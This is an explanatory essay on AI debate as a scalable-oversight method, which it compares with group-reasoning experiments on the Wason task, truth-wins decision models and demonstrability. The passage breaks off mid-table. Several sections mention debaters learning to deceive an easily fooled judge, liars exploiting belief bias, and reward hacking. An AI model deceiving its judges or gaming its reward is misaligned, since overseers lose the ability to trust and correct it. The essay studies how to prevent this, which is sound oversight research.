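# What group reasoning experiments predict about when AI debate helps human judges

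## AI debate and what experiments on groups can say about it

AI debate is a way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their answers. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it while at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that true answers would be easier to defend than false ones.

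Psychologists tested a similar hope decades earlier. They gave small groups a problem, let them discuss it, and recorded whether members who began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Sometimes a single member with the correct answer persuaded the others, and sometimes the group talked that member out of it. The conditions that determine which outcome occurs are a plausible guide to when a debate judge will pick the true answer. The comparison is imperfect because the judge watches the argument instead of taking part, and one of the debaters is usually assigned to defend a false answer.

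### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers train current models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rated highly. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip, a person can't do the task but can tell a good performance from a bad one. For a third kind of task, people can do neither. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives the example of a rater who reads a long program and may have no idea whether it will run. Training on that rater's opinion rewards code that looks right, even if it doesn't run.

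Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work their supervisors cannot fully check without help.

### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a judge who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters keep taking turns until they reach a length limit or one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge then declares a winner, and the training algorithm rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, it favours truth only through the judge's instructions, for instance to pick whichever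 debater said the most useful true thing.

The exchange leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Strong debaters avoid lines of argument they expect to lose, so the line they choose is evidence about the ones they avoided. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still get a fair idea of which one is stronger by watching a single game.

AI debate is proposed as a training method. After training, developers can stop staging debates and use the model's opening answer, since a model that has faced a capable opponent many times should have learned to open with something it can defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and found less reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it) than with ordinary training on AI feedback. Most debate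 experiments involve no training and measure only how often the judge picks the correct answer. The judge's accuracy matters for training too, because debaters will learn to deceive a judge who is easily fooled.

Experiments also differ from the proposal in how debaters get their answers. In the proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters normally assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Irving and colleagues did this themselves, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce it.

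### The premise and what it assumes

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give an example where this is clearly true. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and there are too many for the judge to count. The rules also require Alice to say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

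The same reasoning yields a theorem. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues rightly treat the theorem as an analogy, since it assumes a judge who checks each step without error. With a person judging, the premise holds only if the true side has a better argument available, the judge can recognise that it is better, and the judge then picks the answer it supports.

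Each of these can fail while the other two hold. There may be no usable better argument when the case for the truth consists of many weak pieces of evidence, because a debate follows one line of argument, while the judge needs to weigh all the evidence together. There is also no better argument when the judge has nothing to check, such as when the question is how a hidden coin landed.

Another example in the 2018 paper raises the problem of whether a judge can recognize a valid inference. The debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long and narrow the dispute to one inference, which may contain terms the judge has never met. A judge can sometimes verify the logic without knowing them. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and left open whether people can do it reliably.

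A judge may also understand the better argument and still stick with the wrong answer. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and a debater could learn to exploit it.

The 2018 paper's one reported experiment bears mainly on whether a better argument is available. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The liar could pick whichever false digit worked best but had to name it in advance. Without this rule, the honest debater's win rate dropped to 74.4%. The result is encouraging but limited, because the debaters could not misreport the pixels and the classifier had no initial opinion to give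 up.

Group experiments are more informative about recognising an argument and acting on it, because participants have both limited understanding and their own opinions. Psychologists use the term "demonstrability" for the extent to which someone with the correct answer can show others that it is correct.

### What the comparison conditions measure

A judge who is right after 75% of debates may have known 75% of the answers beforehand. Researchers therefore compare debate with other conditions, and much of the apparent disagreement between experiments arises because researchers chose different conditions for comparison.

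In direct answering, the judge answers without any AI argument. If debate beats direct answering, it has added something to what the judge already knew, but the comparison doesn't show what. When the debaters can quote from a text that the judge cannot see, the unaided judge is close to guessing, and a few quoted sentences might produce the whole gain even if the debaters' arguing against each other adds nothing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that how debate compared with direct answering varied with the type of task.

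*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a condition called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge can usually ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time by design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this set-up resembles the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

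A judge's score in consultancy is (*p* + *q*)/2, where *p* is the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the truth and *q* is the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the false answer. A judge who always agrees with the consultant has *p* = 100% and *q* = 0, and so scores 50%, the same as guessing. More persuasive consultants raise *p* and lower *q*, and the score drops if *q* falls by more than *p* rises. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which this happened, with stronger consultants winning more agreement from judges and leaving them less accurate.

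So when debate beats consultancy, it shows that an opposing voice protects the judge from a misleading adviser, but debate may still be worse than no advice at all. For example, a judge might score 70% alone, 60% with a consultant and 68% after a debate. The consultancy score also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. With *p* = 90% and *q* = 30%, the judge scores 60% if the consultant is wrong half the time, but 84% if the consultant is wrong only one time in ten. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues partly address this with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

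Neither condition isolates refutation, the subject of the 2018 premise. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) came closer in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by using double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy is an estimate of what the rebuttals contribute.

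Another option is to ask the same judge before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with 507 human participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. However, roughly half of the gain from debate is no more than guessing would produce, because people who start at 41.3% on two-option questions would rise to about 50% if they then guessed at random.

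Before-and-after data do allow a more useful breakdown. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong judges who end with the right answer. The loss rate, *l*, is the share of initially right judges who end with the wrong one. If a share *a* of judges start out right, the share who are right at the end is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

and debate helps only when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *a* × *l*. Carro and colleagues' gain would need a correction rate of 28% if no judge lost a right answer, and 42% if a fifth of them did. For judges who start at 90%, even a loss rate of 5% cancels a correction rate of 45%. A procedure that is good at changing wrong minds can therefore look useless, or worse, with judges who already know most of the answers.

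### Why debate researchers turned to experiments on people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine learning research alone could not establish whether people are good enough judges for debate. They thought debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies, improving the answers of a judge who gives up a bias once someone exposes it and worsening those of a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed. They suggested that there might be a threshold of ability between these two cases, but said this was only an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

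Language models in 2019 could not sustain a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Their requirements for a good test are still a useful checklist. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge needs some facts to check. The full argument should be too long to lay out within the debate. The debaters' tone or hesitation should not reveal who is lying. Irving and Askell also saw a problem that adding participants would not solve. The test should measure how well judges do against the best possible debaters, but people may be poor liars because they lack practice or inclination, which would make the honest side look stronger than it is.

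Models can now debate, as they did in Carro and colleagues' study, which largely removes that reason for using human debaters. The uncertainty about human judges remains, and AISI took it up in 2025. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, described the team's initial focus as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, and AISI ranks debate "among the most promising candidates" for doing this. AISI's cognitive science agenda, which draws on Irving and Askell, includes questions that a psychologist of groups would recognise, such as whether raters do better if they discuss their preferences first and whether confident raters should be given more weight.

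*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's judgements feed into every stage of alignment training, yet researchers have barely examined how people make them. It names five bottlenecks, two of which apply directly to a debate judge. "Expertise-limited verification" could prevent the judge from recognising the better argument, and biased, context-sensitive judgement could prevent a judge who recognises it from acting on it. The other three are contested values, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, invites cognitive scientists to work on how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones.

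### Where a discussion group and a debate differ

Much of the link between group experiments and AI debate is inferred and has not been tested. Irving and Askell suggested turning existing psychological tasks into debates, and cited one study in which pairs of people who disagreed about a labelling task discussed it and could then revise their answers. Each person in those pairs was both a debater and a judge. A finding about such pairs applies to a debate judge only if whatever caused it in the discussion also affects someone who reads a transcript. Four differences between discussing a task and reading a transcript bear on whether it does.

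One difference is where the answers come from. If nobody in a group starts with the right answer, the discussion has to produce it. In a debate experiment, the right answer is always one of the two on offer. The closest comparison is therefore with groups in which at least one member is correct from the start. It is better to compare correction rates than raw scores, since a judge choosing between two options gets half of them right by guessing. In the original version of the debate game, the right answer may not be on offer, because both debaters can open with the same mistake.

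Group members also mostly believe what they say. Someone who is wrong can be persuaded partway through, which leaves the wrong answer without its defender. In AI debate, Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if it switches arguments, though they concede that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. The judge therefore hears the false case argued as strongly as possible until the end, by a debater that may have been assigned it. Some AI procedures are more like group discussion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one in which models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

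Discussion groups also differ from AI debates in the relative ability of the participants. People in a discussion experiment are usually peers, so a member who has seen the answer is explaining it to others who could have found it themselves. Debaters are meant to be much more capable than the judge but about equal to each other. Experimenters create this difference with either an information gap, where the debaters see facts that the judge does not, or a skill gap, where everyone sees the same facts but the debaters reason better or know the field. Success among peers is weak evidence that a judge could follow an argument from a much more capable debater. It is more worrying when peers fail, though a debate includes an expert advocate for the right answer, which most groups lack.

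Finally, the judge decides as a spectator rather than as a member of the group. This may make it easier to change sides, since the judge hasn't defended a position in front of others. But a spectator can also misunderstand the debate without anyone noticing. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science with little input from the layperson who was judging. The layperson misread the question and picked the expert who was lying. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt with questions, as members of a discussion group can.

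## Wason's card problem and the test for whether truth wins

The best-known case of people talking each other out of a wrong answer involves the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four?

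The correct choice is E and 7, but most people pick E and 4. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. Nothing on the back of the 4 or the K could break it. A vowel on the back of the 4 would obey the rule, and the rule doesn't apply to cards with a consonant.

In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) give two reasons for studying groups with this task. Nearly everyone fails in the same way, so a vote would usually return the wrong answer. Someone who understands the right answer can also explain it fairly easily, mostly by asking "What if there's an A behind the 7?" Lucky guesses are also rare, because four cards allow 16 selections.

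### From 9% alone to 75% in groups

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the other 111 worked in 20 groups of five or six. In ten of the groups, members answered on their own before discussing the problem, while the other ten went straight to discussion.

Of the students working alone, 9% chose E and 7, compared with 75% of the groups. The groups whose members had first answered alone did slightly better than the others (80% against 70%), but the difference was one group.

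Peer pressure is an unlikely explanation, because most people start with a wrong answer and pressure to agree would usually have favoured that answer. Moshman and Geil also examined the discussions and concluded that the students had reasoned together and had not simply imitated a member who knew the answer. Groups typically built a more sophisticated set of arguments than most individuals produce.

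That claim goes further than saying the best reasoner persuaded the others, because it implies that some groups reached an answer none of their members had at the start. Checking it against the numbers requires knowing how many groups would have contained a solver anyway.

### How well a group should do if it only passes answers on

A group of five has five chances of including someone who can solve the problem. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, turned this into a baseline. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of solving the problem alone. The probability that one person fails is 1 − *p*. If *n* people succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

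1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is also the success rate of a group that follows the truth-wins rule, adopting the correct answer whenever at least one member has it. A lower rate means the group failed to adopt correct answers that its members had, while a higher rate means it found correct answers that no member had.

Lorge and Solomon used the formula to reanalyse an experiment that Marjorie Shaw had run some twenty years earlier. Her students tackled three transport puzzles, either alone or in groups of four. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives had to cross a river in a boat that held three people. Three of 21 individuals (14%) solved it, and so did three of five groups (60%). This gap is weak evidence that discussion helped, because the formula predicts 46% without any joint reasoning, and five groups are far too few to tell 46% from 60%. The result was similar for the Tower of Hanoi,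 a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, with 33% predicted and 40% observed. For the remaining puzzle, which no individual solved, the formula predicted that no group would succeed, but three did. That prediction depends on an estimate of *p* = 0 from 21 people, which is probably too low.

For the Wason task, *p* = 0.09 gives a baseline of 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. Moshman and Geil's groups did nearly twice as well, at 75%. If every solver in a group of five persuaded the rest, about 60% of the groups without a solver must have worked out the answer together to reach that rate. If some solvers failed to persuade their groups, that share is higher.

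This inference is uncertain from the 1998 experiment alone, because the 9% is three students out of 32. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, and a rate of 24% would let groups of five reach 75% through truth wins alone. Larger samples do suggest a low rate. In *DeliData* (2021), an online collection of group discussions, about 11% of roughly 1,600 people solved the task before talking to anyone. If that rate also held for Moshman and Geil's students, the truth-wins baseline would be 44% to 50%, and truth wins alone would produce 15 or more successes in 20 groups only about 1% of the time.

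The design has two other gaps. Only half the groups answered individually first, so there is no record of which answers members of the other groups held before the discussion. Discussion also gives people more time on the problem, so a member might solve it privately while the others talk. Ruling this out would take a control condition in which people reconsider the problem alone for as long as the discussions lasted.

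### How far the result replicates

Later experiments also found gains, but most were smaller. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports two of them. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), the share of correct answers was 9% for people working alone and 50% in groups. In a 2016 experiment in Japan by Hugo Mercier and others, the figures were 20% and 63%. The Japanese result matters partly because critics had suspected that argument helps only in Western cultures, where people are more comfortable with open disagreement.

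*DeliData* is the largest of these data sets, with 500 groups of two to five people (3.16 on average). Participants answered alone, discussed the task in a text chat and then each answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%.

To make these results easier to compare, the last column of the table gives the group size at which the truth-wins baseline alone would produce the observed rate.

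| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Group size needed under truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% | 15 |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | 7 to 8 |
| Mercier and others, Japan | 20% | 63% | 4 to 5 |
| *DeliData* | 11% | 33% | 3 to 4 |

Only the first two rows suggest that groups found answers no member had brought. In the second row, feedback may explain part of the excess, since Maciejovsky and Budescu name payoff feedback and the pooling of information as main causes of what their participants learned. The Japanese groups did about as well as groups of four or five would if they adopted any correct answer a member already had. *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective than individual solving?* (2011) reports that only four of 32 pairs succeeded. That is 12.5%, below the 17% baseline for pairs at *p* = 0.09.

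The gain in *DeliData* was 22 percentage points, against 66 in the 1998 experiment. Its groups were smaller, so fewer of them contained a solver, which explains some of the difference. The conversations were also very short, averaging 28 messages of eight to nine words each, or about 240 words for the whole group. Participants submitted their own answers at the end, so someone who wasn't convinced could stop arguing. Accuracy rose more in a pilot for the same project, from 19% to 57%, so the size of the effect seems to vary a good deal with the participants and the setting.

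The apparent benefit of discussion also depends on the scoring. Karadzhov and colleagues give a quarter of a point for each card that a participant correctly selects or leaves unselected, so the usual wrong answer, E and 4, scores 0.5. On this scale, the same discussions raised the average from 0.59 to 0.72, which sounds much less impressive than a tripling of correct answers.

### Answers that nobody brought

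Lorge and Solomon offered a second model that explains how a group could find an answer none of its members had. It assumes that a problem has two stages and that different people can do different stages. A group then succeeds if its members can do both stages between them. Shaw's records fit this idea. On the jealous-husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the five groups did.

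The Wason task divides naturally in the same way. One insight is that you must turn over the 7, and the other is that you needn't turn over the 4. Somebody who picks only the E has avoided the second mistake while still making the first. Suppose 9% of people have both insights, 10% have only the one about the 7, and 35% have only the one about the 4. A group of five fails if nobody sees the point about the 7 or nobody sees the point about the 4. The probability of failure is

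0.81⁵ + 0.56⁵ − 0.46⁵ = 38%,

where the last term avoids counting twice the groups that have neither insight. So the group succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 38% under the simple baseline. The percentages for the partial insights are invented, but they show that a group can do much better than its best member without any unusual creativity. The members only have to recognise a correct point when somebody makes it.

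*DeliData* provides more direct evidence because it records everyone's first answer. In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person ended up correct, nobody was correct at the start. Some members of those groups may have found the answer on their own at the second attempt, so 43.8% is an upper limit on how often the conversation was responsible.

Karadzhov and colleagues then asked what predicted a group's improvement in these chats. The number of different first answers was a clear predictor (p = 0.001). Having a correct answer among them was not quite significant (p = 0.079). Groups of three or more improved more than pairs, but group size no longer predicted improvement once the analysis controlled for the variety of first answers.

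Karadzhov and colleagues measured the average improvement across all members. A member who starts with a perfect score can't improve, so groups with a correct member had less room to gain. Their result therefore doesn't show that variety matters more than having someone who is right. It does fit the two-stage model, since people who make different mistakes are more likely to hold different pieces of the solution.

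Groups don't manage this on every kind of problem. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, had groups of four work out a hidden rule about playing cards from examples. Very few of the hypotheses that first came up in group discussion were correct.

### Other rules a group might follow

Truth wins is only one way that first answers could turn into a group decision. In *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), James Davis set out a general method for comparing such rules. Researchers record what each member thinks before the discussion, then ask which rule best predicts what the group decides. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, list five candidates:

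- Truth wins: the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it.
- Truth-supported wins: the group adopts the correct answer if at least two members have it.
- Majority: the group adopts the answer that most members hold. Massolo and Traversi require two-thirds, while the example below requires more than half.
- Proportionality: the chance that the group adopts an answer equals the share of members who hold it.
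- Equiprobability: every answer that at least one member holds has the same chance.

Each rule amounts to a list of probabilities *d*(*r*), the chance that a group ends up right if *r* of its members start out right. When members answer independently, the share of groups with exactly *r* correct members is

π(*r*) = [*n*! / (*r*!(*n* − *r*)!)] × *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The success rate that the rule predicts is the sum of π(*r*) times *d*(*r*) over all values of *r*. The next table shows this rate for groups of five on a problem that 30% of people can solve alone, assuming that everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

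| Members right at the start | Share of groups | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority | Proportionality | Equiprobability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
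| All groups | 100% | 83% | 47% | 16% | 30% | 42% |

The same people would succeed 83% of the time under truth wins but 16% under majority rule, which is less often than if each had worked alone. Discussion helps people on hard problems only if a correct minority can prevail.

The first three rules make identical predictions whenever most members start out right. On an easy problem, nearly every group fits all three, so a high overall fit is weak evidence for any one of them. In Massolo and Traversi's own data, from groups judging syllogisms, truth wins matched 79% of the decisions and majority rule matched 69%, yet groups with only one correct member got the answer right 27% of the time. Groups that start with a single correct member are therefore the informative ones.

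### How often one correct member is enough

In *DeliData*, a lone correct member convinced someone else in 35% of cases. This is far short of truth wins, which predicts that a lone correct member will always convince the whole group.

If truth wins, about 31% of *DeliData* participants should finish with the right answer, given that 11% start with it and the average group has 3.16 members. The observed figure is 33%. This agreement is a coincidence, because many groups with a correct member failed to follow that person, while other groups reached the right answer without a correct member. The same could be true of the Japanese result, and comparing totals would not show it.

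On other problems, the evidence about lone correct members is mixed. *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (Boku, Yama and Mercier, 2018) used a different logical problem and found that groups with one correct member agreed on that member's answer. But Laughlin and colleagues' groups produced only about as many correct hypotheses as their second-best member would have alone. This fits truth-supported wins, because the second-best member is right only if at least two people are. Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that a 1982 review of fifty years of research found that groups typically perform at the level of their second-best member.

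Collins also describes a 1938 experiment in which Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. The group's answer was right 79% of the time when most members started out right, and 44% of the time when most started out wrong. So the correct side had an advantage beyond its numbers, but a wrong minority still prevailed over a correct majority about one time in five. Overall, discussion produced the right answer only slightly more often than a simple vote (66% against 62%).

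### What this predicts for a debate judge

Groups fail on the Wason task mainly because most of them contain no solver, and a debate in which one side always has the correct answer avoids this problem. The relevant figure for debate is therefore how often people accept a correct answer that has one supporter. The 75% figure from 1998 doesn't measure this, because it combines groups that adopted an answer with groups that had to work one out.

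We can use the decision rules to predict the outcome of a debate if we treat it as a group of three, with two debaters who never change their answers and a judge who decides. At the start, one of the three supports the correct answer if the judge is wrong, and two do if the judge is right.

Under truth wins, every judge who starts out wrong ends up right and nobody moves the other way, so the correction rate is 100% and the loss rate is zero. Under truth-supported wins or majority rule, judges keep their first answers, so both rates are zero and debate does no better than direct answering. Both rates are one-third under proportionality and 50% under equiprobability, which is the same as guessing.

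The accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Given the initial 41.3%, truth wins predicts a final accuracy of 100%, equiprobability predicts 50%, proportionality predicts 47%, and the other two rules predict no change. The judges did better than they would have if the correct advocate had only an equal chance of persuading them, but their final accuracy was much closer to guessing than to what truth wins predicts. Their questions probably had no single point that settles the matter, as the 7 card does in Wason's problem.

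The prediction is much more favourable for a debate about a problem like Wason's. The honest debater can point out that there might be a vowel behind the 7, and the other debater has no good reply. Most judges who start with E and 4 should switch to E and 7, and very few who start with E and 7 should abandon it. The correction rate should be well above the 50% that guessing would produce and the 35% in *DeliData*, where a correct member might have been unable to explain the answer or might not have tried. If it isn't, the likely reason is that people in groups benefit from taking part in the reasoning, which a judge reading a transcript doesn't do.

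Augustinova (2008), in *Falsification cueing in collective reasoning*, gave people a hint to look for cases that would break the rule. Groups used the hint, but individuals didn't. A debater can spell out the whole argument rather than just hint at it, but the result suggests that people reading alone may not follow up a useful hint. Letting the judge ask questions should therefore help most when the honest debater's argument leaves a step for the judge to fill in.

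Competition between the debaters is less of a concern. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to work best when people disagree but have a common incentive. Debaters rewarded for winning don't have one. But when Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced cooperative discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants competed, people learned just as much. This result only partly resolves the concern, because the participants got feedback on their payoffs, and a debate judge usually gets no such signal before deciding.

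The prediction changes under the original proposal, where both debaters may open with E and 4. They would then have nothing to argue about, and the judge would hear no case for turning over the 7. A discussion group, by contrast, can recover from a shared mistake, as some of the *DeliData* groups apparently did, because its members can drop their first answers and combine what each of them has noticed.

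## What makes a correct answer demonstrable

In Wason's card problem, one remark about the 7 can settle the argument, but most questions can't be settled that way. In 1980 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin proposed that group tasks lie on a continuum from purely intellective to purely judgmental. A purely intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has an answer that is right or wrong under rules the members share. A purely judgmental task might be a committee's choice of the best painting in an art show. The committee has to decide whether technique, originality or emotional force matters most, and its decision establishes which painting counts as best. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

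A question can have a true answer and still belong near the judgmental end. Levine and Smith's *Group Cognition* gives jury decisions as the standard example. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the jurors usually can't prove to each other which. They apply different criteria, or weigh the same criteria differently, and deliberate until they reach a consensus.

### The four conditions

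Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions that make a correct answer demonstrable:

- The group agrees on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as the rules of algebra.
- The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem can recognise a correct answer when someone proposes it.
- A member who has the correct answer also has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

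Wason's problem comes close to meeting all four conditions. The rule and the visible faces of the cards give people all the information they need, and those who chose E and 4 can usually follow the argument that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The group is less certain to have a shared system, because some people take "every vowel has an even number" to mean also that every even number has a vowel. On that reading all four cards need turning over, so an argument for turning over only two sounds wrong. The last condition can also fail, if someone who chose E and 7 can't explain why. Either problem could help explain why lone correct members in *DeliData* so often failed to convince anyone.

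Levine and Smith point out that few tasks fully meet the conditions, and that demonstrability depends on the people as well as the task. The area of a circle with a radius of 5 is demonstrably about 78.5 to anyone who remembers the formula, but not to six-year-olds.

### How many supporters a correct answer needs

Laughlin and Ellis tested their account on mathematics problems, which they considered the clearest case of demonstrability. Discussion improved performance, and truth wins described the groups' decisions best: one member with the correct answer was generally enough. They proposed a general relationship, in which the number of supporters an answer needs falls as its demonstrability rises. Levine and Smith set out the pattern as follows, taking the first two rows from Laughlin and Ellis and the third mainly from research on juries:

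| Kind of task | Examples | Supporters the correct answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is obvious once proposed | Algebra, the Tower of Hanoi | One |
| Correct answer is demonstrable but less obvious | Vocabulary, general knowledge, analogies | Two |
| No demonstrable answer | Mock jury verdicts, matters of attitude | A majority |

Vocabulary questions show why a second supporter might matter. Someone who knows that "enervate" means to weaken can only say so, and another member may feel just as sure that it means to energise. A second person who remembers the right meaning adds evidence that the first couldn't provide. A dictionary would be better evidence, and a group that had one should need only a single supporter.

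On the most intellective tasks, groups can do better than their best member would alone. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out which of ten numbers each of ten letters stood for, with feedback after every attempt. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs needed more attempts than the larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

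When a debate judge starts out wrong, the honest debater is like the only correct member of a group. If Laughlin and Ellis's relationship also holds for debate, debate should correct these judges on algebra but often fail to correct them on vocabulary, unless the honest debater can point to something like the dictionary.

The tendency of larger factions to prevail in groups is less useful for predicting debates on judgmental questions, because neither side of a debate has a majority. Levine and Smith list four possible reasons why larger factions prevail: they have more arguments and speaking time, they can reward or punish dissenters, people feel insecure in a minority, and everyone wants to reach agreement. A debate with equal speaking time and a solitary judge removes most of these influences. But nothing in the procedure makes the better answer easier to recognise, so the verdict probably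 depends on what the judge already thought or on which debater is more persuasive.

### Rejecting a wrong answer and recognising a right one

The rule-induction task that Laughlin used for many years has both an intellective and a judgmental part. The experimenter chooses a secret rule, such as "diamonds", and lays down a card that fits it, perhaps the four of diamonds. Each member writes down a guess. The group then agrees on a guess, such as "fours", and picks a card to test it. If the group plays the four of spades, the experimenter reports that it doesn't fit, so everyone can see that "fours" is wrong. But "diamonds", "red cards" and "even-numbered diamonds" are all still possible, and the cards played so far don't show which is right. Groups often choose among the remaining guesses by counting how many members support each one.

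In their 1991 study, Laughlin and colleagues scored these two parts separately, comparing groups of four with sets of four people working independently. The groups only matched the second-best individual at proposing the correct rule, but they matched the best at avoiding rules that the cards had already ruled out. More evidence helped the groups and the two best individuals, but not the two weakest, who presumably couldn't use it.

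The gap between recognising truth and rejecting error can change. In a second experiment, Laughlin and colleagues used five sets of hypotheses and evidence and allowed more time. Groups then matched the best individuals on both measures. Since both the materials and the time changed, it is hard to tell which helped.

The first experiment suggests that an honest debater should look for one checkable fact that contradicts the false answer before trying to build a full case for the true one. This can be enough when the judge knows that exactly one of two answers is correct, because ruling out one proves the other. It isn't enough in the original version of the debate game, where both answers may be false.

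Refutation also has limits that the card game doesn't show. A skilled liar will prefer a false answer that fits everything the judge can see, as "red cards" did. The liar can also attack the honest debater's argument. People sometimes defend true answers with faulty reasoning, and a judge who sees the fault may reject the answer too. The experimenters scored groups on their proposed rules, not their arguments, so the results don't show how often people make this mistake.

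### Is the idea circular?

If psychologists call a problem demonstrable because lone correct members persuade their groups to adopt the answer, then it is true by definition that truth wins on demonstrable problems. The distinction between obvious and less obvious answers in the table above is open to the same objection, because the easiest way to tell them apart is to count how many supporters an answer needs before the group adopts it.

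Researchers can avoid the circle by checking the four conditions before any discussion takes place. *The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) did this for the third condition, recognition. It used two kinds of puzzle from computer science that are both hard to solve but differ in how hard a solution is to check. In one, people had to find a closed loop through a network that visits every point exactly once. You can check a proposed loop by tracing it. In the other, a game called Geography, two players take turns moving along the arrows of a network without returning to a point, and a player who cannot move loses. People had to pick a move that guarantees a win. To check a proposed move, you have to consider every reply the opponent could make, every response to that reply, and so on.

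The online experiment had 296 participants, each of whom got an easy or hard version of one puzzle. They tried to solve it and then saw three solutions: a correct one, a wrong one and their own. They had to accept or reject each. The two hard puzzles were about equally difficult to solve, with success rates between 17% and 19%. People who failed to solve them differed greatly in what they could recognise:

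| People who had not solved the puzzle | Loop puzzle | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct solution | 88% | 36% |
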